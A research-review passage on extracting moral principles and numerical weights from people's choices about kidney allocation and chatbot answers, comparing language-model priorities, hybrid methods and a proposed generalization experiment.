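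In a dataset about harmless chatbot answers, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom. People didn't favor any one principle in every conflict, so they were trading principles off instead of following a strict order.

Buyl and colleagues then estimated the same weights for language models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 35% and 37% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the people in this dataset, compared with 50% for a random order. An executor can therefore accept every principle on a list and still resolve many conflicts differently from the people whose choices produced it.

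These priority weights describe how often one principle beats another, averaged over the conflicts in the data, and ignore how much is at stake in each conflict. This matters for kidney allocation, because "more years" would have the same weight against "more dependants" whether the difference was one year or twenty. The estimates also depend on GPT-4o's judgements of which option each principle favoured. Even when the principles all favoured the same option, people chose differently 29% of the time in this dataset, so the 21 principles evidently missed some of what people cared about, unless many of the answers were careless.

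### A language model's own priorities between patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* suggests what weights a language model might supply for allocating kidneys. It tested models on the eight patients that Freedman and colleagues had used. The patients differ in age, drinking and whether they have had skin cancer. Each model judged each of the 28 pairs thirty times, without being given a list of principles.

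Several models let a single attribute decide. Both versions of DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Two pairs show how this differs from what people do. The percentages for people follow from the scores that Freedman and colleagues estimated:

| Pair | People | DeepSeek | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
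| Aged 30, heavy drinker, healthy, or aged 70, light drinker, healthy | 60% choose the younger | Younger | Older |
| Aged 30, heavy drinker, past cancer, or aged 70, light drinker, healthy | 66% choose the older | Younger | Older |

Most people favour a younger patient who drinks heavily over an older one who drinks lightly, but the majority switches to the older patient if the younger one has also had cancer. Neither group of models reproduces this pattern. If a hospital extracted "prefer younger patients" and "prefer lighter drinkers" from people's choices and gave both principles to one of these models, the model might well apply its own strict priority between them. The study didn't test this, and an explicit list could instead make a model more flexible.

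When two patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models generally sided with the human majority, so checking these principles one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. The models' priorities became visible only when the attributes conflicted. But some models departed from the majority even when the patients differed only in number of dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants.

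Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, so the particular priorities may be out of date. Training can also change a model's priorities. After training on 3,960 human decisions about kidneys, the small model Qwen-3-14B correctly predicted 77% of further decisions, up from 58%. But a committee can't read the resulting trade-off rule, because it is hidden inside the network.

More recent models don't necessarily have settled priorities either. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as a betrayal of loyalty or an act of unfairness. They used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. Only 36 sets fitted a single ranking of the values, even by a lenient standard. Reversing the order changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons.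 GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so they may be more consistent in normal use.

Averaging over all these sets hid the instability, so four of the five models seemed to share almost the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. An analyst who estimates an executor's priorities from pooled answers could be misled in the same way, and should at least check whether the estimated priorities change when the order of the patients does.

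A fixed set of weights may also be too simple a description of an executor. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) examined how ten leading models judge people described by two acts. The sum of a model's ratings of the separate acts explained 73% of the variation in its ratings of the people, but the more extreme act counted extra. The average bonus was 35 points on the Elo rating scale, enough to turn an even contest into one with odds of about 55 to 45.

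### Extraction from moral judgments

In the closest study of moral judgments, *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) extracted features instead of principles. They asked 101 people to judge 300 short scenarios about euthanasia, killing to protect someone, two kinds of lying, stealing and illegal protest. Participants could blame the person, support them or stay neutral. Software grouped scenarios about the same act that had received similar judgments, and a language model proposed yes-or-no features that set each group apart, such as whether the act took place at night. The software then learned a weight for each feature.

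The weights determine the judgment when features point in different directions, which a plain list can't do. The system matched the majority judgment in about 60% of scenarios, while language models that judged the scenarios directly matched it in about 30%. Random guessing among the three possible answers would do roughly as well as those models, so outperforming them is not a demanding test. The scenarios also concern single acts, so the study doesn't show how well the approach would work for choices between two patients.

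A language model can also add details that a case doesn't contain. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The features the model assigned include "armed attacker", although nothing in the printed scenario indicates that the stranger had a weapon. People fill in missing details too, as the kidney interviews showed, but the details the model adds become part of the data.

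A person's choices also don't establish which principle they had in mind. Clifford and colleagues extracted two lists of principles from the same data, using a different language model for each. One emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while the other emphasised practical advice and inviting the user to say more. The lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of people's choices, so their accuracy is no reason to prefer either as an account of what people were thinking. Findeis and colleagues likewise warn that the principles they extracted may not be the ones people used.

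*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) extracts principles from the reasons people write down for their choices. In one example, a user types a nonsense sentence and two chatbot answers politely ask for clarification. The preferred answer is longer and more specific, so a model given only the choice might produce a principle about detail. But the person who made the choice had objected to the other answer's dismissive tone.

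They also added general principles from people's statements about how AI should behave, because choices rarely reveal concerns that never come up in the data. Likewise, if none of the pairs in a kidney survey differ in race, the extracted principles won't include one against using race, however strongly respondents feel about it.

Survey participants preferred the resulting list to one made by Inverse Constitutional AI and considered it more coherent and better grounded morally. Since the new list also included the general principles, the result doesn't show how much the written reasons contributed.

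Written reasons could also help with the missing rule. Samir might explain that he chose a patient with two dependants because the other patient would gain only a few more years. His reason gives a rough exchange rate between dependants and years of life. But Bell and colleagues have a language model rewrite each reason as a general principle, and a model could easily shorten Samir's to "prefer patients with dependants". To keep the exchange rate, researchers would have to instruct the model to include what the respondent was giving up and how much of it.

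## Fixed features or ordinary-language principles

A committee could receive Ruth's views on who should get a kidney as weights or as principles. A utility model would produce weights, 0.10 for a year of life and 0.30 for a dependant. Principle extraction would produce two sentences, "Prefer the patient with more dependants" and "Prefer the patient who would gain more years." Both forms summarise the same choices, but they have different uses.

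### Reading a weight and reading a principle

The main advantage of weights is that anyone can work out what follows from them. Using Ruth's two weights, a committee member can score any two patients by hand, calculate how many extra years outweigh a dependant, and check whether the hospital's software applies the weights correctly.

To do this, the member has to know what the numbers refer to. The weight of 0.30 is for each dependant, not for having any, so its importance depends on how much the patients differ in their number of dependants. The member also has to know who counts as a dependant, because a weight of 0.30 would mean something different in the survey that Keswani and colleagues repeated over several sessions, which counted children, than in one by Boerstler and colleagues, which asked about elderly dependants.

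A principle needs much less explanation. Someone who thinks parents shouldn't come first can object to "prefer the patient with more dependants" on first reading it, and Ruth can say whether it is what she meant. But the list doesn't show how much weight she gives each principle relative to the other, so the committee can't tell who would get the kidney when the two conflict.

A good test of interpretability would be to give some readers the weights and others the principles, then ask both groups to predict the rule's decisions in new cases. Researchers more often ask whether a description makes sense. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) had three machine-learning researchers rate 47 descriptions of what people like or dislike in chatbot answers. The raters found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. This is encouraging, but a person can understand a description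 and still be unable to predict a choice from it.

### Two kinds of new case

"Generalization" can mean handling new combinations of familiar features, or handling a consideration that nobody coded. The two approaches have opposite strengths here.

Weights apply automatically to new combinations of features. If Ruth never saw a patient with 18 years to gain and three dependants, her weights still give that patient a score of 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7. The score can be wrong if she uses thresholds or if the new values are far outside the survey's range, but calculating it requires no further judgment. A list of principles also covers every combination, but when the principles conflict, the verdict depends on the executor.

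Clifford and colleagues provide some evidence on how well principles carry over to new pairs of chatbot answers. The table shows how many choices each executor reproduced:

| Principles and executor | Pairs used to select the principles | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% |
| Original, language model | 66.4% | 64.5% |
| Refined, majority vote | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| Refined, language model | 67.2% | 65.5% |

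The majority vote lost almost 9 points with the original principles. Clifford and colleagues had selected the principles that made the vote most accurate on the first set of pairs, so some of them probably fitted only chance patterns in that set. The language model lost much less, perhaps because it relied partly on its own preferences, which don't depend on those pairs.

A patient might have no dependants by the hospital's definition but send half of her wages to her sister's family abroad. The survey included no case like this. A utility model would give her zero for dependants and score her as if she sent nothing, and nothing in its output would show that it had left something out.

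A principle might cover the patient who supports her sister's family. In the example of Samir's three choices, the language model proposed both "prefer the patient with more dependants" and "prefer the patient whose family relies on them". An executor using the second principle would probably count the sister's family in the patient's favour, while one using the first might not. But both principles fit Samir's choices equally well, and the software kept one at random. Principles can therefore apply to cases that weights can't, but the choices may not show how broadly the respondent would want them applied.

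Findeis and colleagues suggest that extracted principles could help "scale feedback to unseen data". Their tests support this for new pairs of the same kind as the old ones. They didn't test whether a principle extracted from one set of considerations predicts what the same people think about a different set.

### A direct test with heart policies

Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare outcomes of the American heart transplant system, and also tested whether a language model could predict participants' answers better than linear weights could. Participants could explain their answers in writing, and 13 of the 26 did so at least once. The researchers tried to predict ten held-out answers from each of these 13, or 130 in total.

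They used three language models in three ways. In the simplest, the model received a participant's earlier answers and explanations and predicted the new ones. In another, it also received the participant's linear weights and the prediction they gave. The last method relied on the weights when they clearly favoured one option (a lead of more than 0.1) and otherwise on the language model's prediction with the weights. The linear weights alone were right 82.3% of the time:

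| Language model | Answers and explanations | Also given the weights | Used only for close cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

The best of the nine results is 79.2%, or 103 correct answers, compared with 107 for the weights. A gap of four answers is too small to show which method is better. If exactly one of the two methods was right on 20 of the answers, for instance, the split would be 12 to 8 in favour of the weights, and a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. The best language-model method was also given the weights. Without them, no language model got more than 95 answers right, a much clearer difference.

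The table suggests that written explanations help least in close cases, even though the weights give little guidance there. If the researchers reused the same predictions in the last two columns, gpt-6-luna with the weights got two more of the clear cases right than the weights alone did, but six fewer of the close ones. This may be partly because the language model could predict a tie, which counted as an error whenever the participant had picked a side.

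The test provides little evidence about principle extraction, because it did not involve extracting any principles. The language model was instructed to infer "the relative weight they place on each metric", using the same six outcomes as the linear model. It was also given each difference between the options as a share of that outcome's range. In effect, it was trying to estimate by inspection the weights that the linear model calculated.

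The conditions also favoured linear weights. An algorithm had chosen about 40 questions per person to estimate those weights, and every held-out case consisted of the same six outcomes, so an explanation could not improve predictions by revealing a consideration outside them. The test suggests that a few written explanations add little to the prediction when the features are fixed and a person has answered many well-chosen questions.

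If the heart participants were about as consistent as those in the repeated kidney survey, 82.3% may already be close to the highest accuracy possible. The kidney participants departed from their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time, so even a method that always predicted the usual answer would have been right only 80% to 94% of the time.

### The analyst's list and the language model's habits

An advantage of using an analyst's list of features is that people can inspect it before the survey begins. A patient group can see that the list includes past crimes and omits caring for a neighbour, and can demand a change. Using a language model instead may turn up considerations the analyst never thought of.

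But a language model has its own habits of description. Movva and colleagues compared their method, which learns features from the texts before anyone names them, with Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to explain each choice. Their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. In votes from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbot answers, it also found a strong preference that Inverse Constitutional AI missed: users voted against answers that refused a request, often when the request was for harmful content. Perhaps language models tend to give respectable reasons for choices, but the comparison doesn't establish why Inverse Constitutional AI missed this preference.

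Whoever writes the dilemmas also imposes features, whichever method is used to analyze the choices. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those that people express in it. If the two options never differ in some respect, no method can reveal whether people care about it.

They illustrate this with two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose participants received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", and these differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice. The two datasets could therefore reveal quite different preferences, even if the same people had taken part in both.

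This limits what principle extraction can add to most existing surveys of dilemmas. In the repeated kidney survey, each patient is described only by values on eight features. A language model reading these profiles may group the features differently or find an exception that the analyst missed, but it can't discover that respondents care about a ninth feature. To do that, it would need patients described in richer prose, or respondents' own reasons.

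### Letting language models propose and a formula weigh

Several methods combine the two approaches. The simplest has a language model propose principles and then fits a weight to each. For every pair, a principle's vote v is 1 if it favours option A, −1 if it favours option B and 0 if it favours neither. A's lead is then

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

and the logistic choice rule turns this into a probability.

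This could save Samir's principle about waiting time, which the software dropped. Suppose dependants and years of life each have a weight of 2 and waiting has a weight of 1. Counting votes for the patient Samir chose as positive, all three of his choices now fit:

| Choice | Dependants | Years | Waiting | Lead of the patient Samir chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
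| 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The committee can read the principles and their weights. It no longer needs a language model to settle conflicts, though it still needs something to decide which patient each principle favours.

The results from Clifford and colleagues suggest that this needn't reduce accuracy much, since a simple majority vote of the refined principles did almost as well as a language model. A weighted vote would be an obvious addition to the executors they compared.

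Its main flaw is that it ignores how much of a feature each option has, as do the priority weights of Buyl and colleagues. For kidney allocation, it would be better to have the language model name a feature and then record how much of it each patient has. The result would be an ordinary utility model with features named by a language model.

The method of Movva and colleagues keeps the amounts. It has three steps:

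1. Software converts each chatbot answer into a long row of numbers that reflects its meaning and subtracts one answer's row from the other's. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, then breaks the difference down into 32 recurring features, about four of which are active in any one pair.
2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes it in words. Another language model uses only the description to judge new pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions whose judgments don't match the feature.
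3. A logistic regression finds a weight for each feature, allowing for the length of the answers.

Across seven datasets, these features captured on average 67% of an opaque neural network's improvement over guessing. The descriptions were also somewhat related to people's stated reasons. In 5,000 pairs where the person had explained their choice, a language model judged that at least one active feature matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for inactive features.

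Movva and colleagues also estimated separate weights for each person, assuming the weights are normally distributed across people, as in the hierarchical models of the Moral Machine. The largest disagreement in Community Alignment was over layout. Most people preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting only this weight for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, slightly improved predictions.

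Even a readable description with an exact weight can mislead. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, because most of the people who chose the answers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The weight would be badly wrong for a question about sustainable travel. The features in a kidney survey could hide similar conditions. For instance, respondents might count drinking against a patient only when it caused the illness.

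Readable features also make it easier to override respondents. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena votes in which users had preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. A model trained on the edited votes scored 46% on a safety test, up from 9%, with no loss on other tests. The correction was sensible, but the researchers decided which preferences to reverse. A kidney exchange that reversed votes it considered prejudiced should publish those votes and its reasons.

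### Starting with people's own priorities

Another way to combine words and weights is to start with what respondents say matters to them. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues did this in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), using a survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The survey's 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, such as having the municipality take the lead or leaving it to the market, and 876 of them explained at least one choice.

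Liscio and colleagues wanted to rank five values for each person. Using choices alone, they gave each value the total points that the person had assigned to the policies it was relevant to. But they had coded cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, which guaranteed that it received 100 points from everybody and came first, whatever people chose.

Their combined method uses the explanations to correct the coding for each person. Suppose someone gives 40 points to a policy and explains this by mentioning the landscape but not cost. The software then stops counting that policy towards cost-effectiveness for that person, and their cost-effectiveness score falls from 100 to 60.

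To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. When the evaluators agreed, the method that used both choices and explanations matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. Using explanations alone worked nearly as well as using both.

This result favours explanations more than it should, because the evaluators had read the explanations and so a method that also used them had an advantage. The evaluators agreed with each other on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right, which Liscio and colleagues say would be the best check.

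People's explanations can also give a distorted picture of their values. On average, leadership ranked last of the five values when the researchers used only choices and first when they used only explanations. But about three quarters of the mentions of leadership came from explanations of a single policy, "The municipality takes the lead and unburdens you", and many participants may have just repeated its wording.

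The method also treats a person's failure to mention a feature as evidence that they don't care about it. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* uses a similar idea in a task about picking mushrooms. Someone who says they like a mushroom for its colour and shape implies that they don't care how heavy it is. This inference is reasonable when a person is describing three simple features, but riskier when someone types one sentence about a kidney patient's children and doesn't bother to mention years of life.

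Flanigan and Si go further and propose letting respondents supply the dimensions of the model. In their method, which they call priority-aware learning, the analyst turns a person's stated priorities into formulas and then infers the weights from that person's choices.

Suppose Tess has two priorities, saving years of life and helping patients with dependants. She gives weight w to years of life, scored as a fraction of 20, and weight 1 − w to dependants. She prefers a patient with 10 years to gain and one dependant to a patient with 20 years to gain and no dependants. If her second priority means that having any dependants earns a full point, her choice implies that 1 − w > 0.5w, so w < 0.67. If it means that each dependant earns half a point, the same choice implies that w < 0.50.

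The analyst's translation therefore affects the weights. Flanigan and Si suggest keeping several possible translations and asking more questions when the difference between them matters. The analyst could ask Tess about two patients who are identical except that one has one dependant and the other has two. If she doesn't mind who gets the kidney, she probably meant "any dependants".

They contrast their proposal with the work of Liscio and colleagues, where a value is a label attached to a policy. In their own proposal, a priority ranks entire decision rules, so it can express concerns such as proportionality, and strong priorities can remain in conflict. They would use a language model only to help people put their priorities into words. The priorities and weights would be kept outside the language model, where people could check and correct them.

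The proposal, still untested, gives respondents the most control over the features, but it depends on people mentioning their most important priorities. Flanigan and Si think this is likely, though people may leave out priorities they are embarrassed by. The proposal could also make respondents' priorities harder to combine, because each person might state a different set.

### An experiment on generalization

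To find out which approach generalizes better, researchers would need to test the same people on both kinds of new case. They could show 300 people pairs of kidney patients described in short paragraphs, and ask them to choose one patient from each pair and explain some of their choices. They would then use the answers to estimate each person's weights, extract a list of principles, and fit a hybrid in which a language model proposes the features.

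One set of test cases would contain new combinations of familiar features. For example, the training cases might include patients with dependants and patients who drink heavily, but no heavy drinker with dependants. The other set would add a fact unlike anything in the training cases, such as a patient having once given a kidney to a stranger or become ill because of a hospital's mistake. Someone who hasn't seen the extracted principles should choose these facts, so that the choice doesn't favour any method.

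Each respondent would judge some pairs with the new fact and some closely matched pairs without it. The researchers could then measure how much the fact changes people's choices and whether each method predicts that change. A utility model with the original features would predict no change. The comparison would be fairer if an analyst added the new fact to the model by hand, without seeing the test answers, since a hospital could do the same.

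A language model might predict the change well using only general information about what most people think about organ donors. To test whether the principles improve its predictions, the model should also be run with no list and with another respondent's list. If Samir's own list predicts his choices better than another respondent's does, it contains something about his moral views that carries over to the new case. If the two lists do equally well, the model is relying on general information, and extracting principles from each person adds nothing to these predictions.

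The study would need far more answers than the heart test. If exactly one of two methods is right on 15% of answers, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 3.4 percentage points with 130 answers and 0.7 points with 3,000. The true figures would be slightly higher because answers from the same person are related. Some test pairs should also appear twice, to show how predictable the respondents are.

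Researchers could try the part about familiar features now. Keswani and colleagues asked the 132 people who completed all five sessions, making about 300 choices each, to describe their decision strategies in writing. Researchers could have a language model apply each person's written strategy to held-back choices, then compare its predictions with those based on the person's weights. The part about new considerations would need new cases, because every patient in that survey is described by the same eight features.
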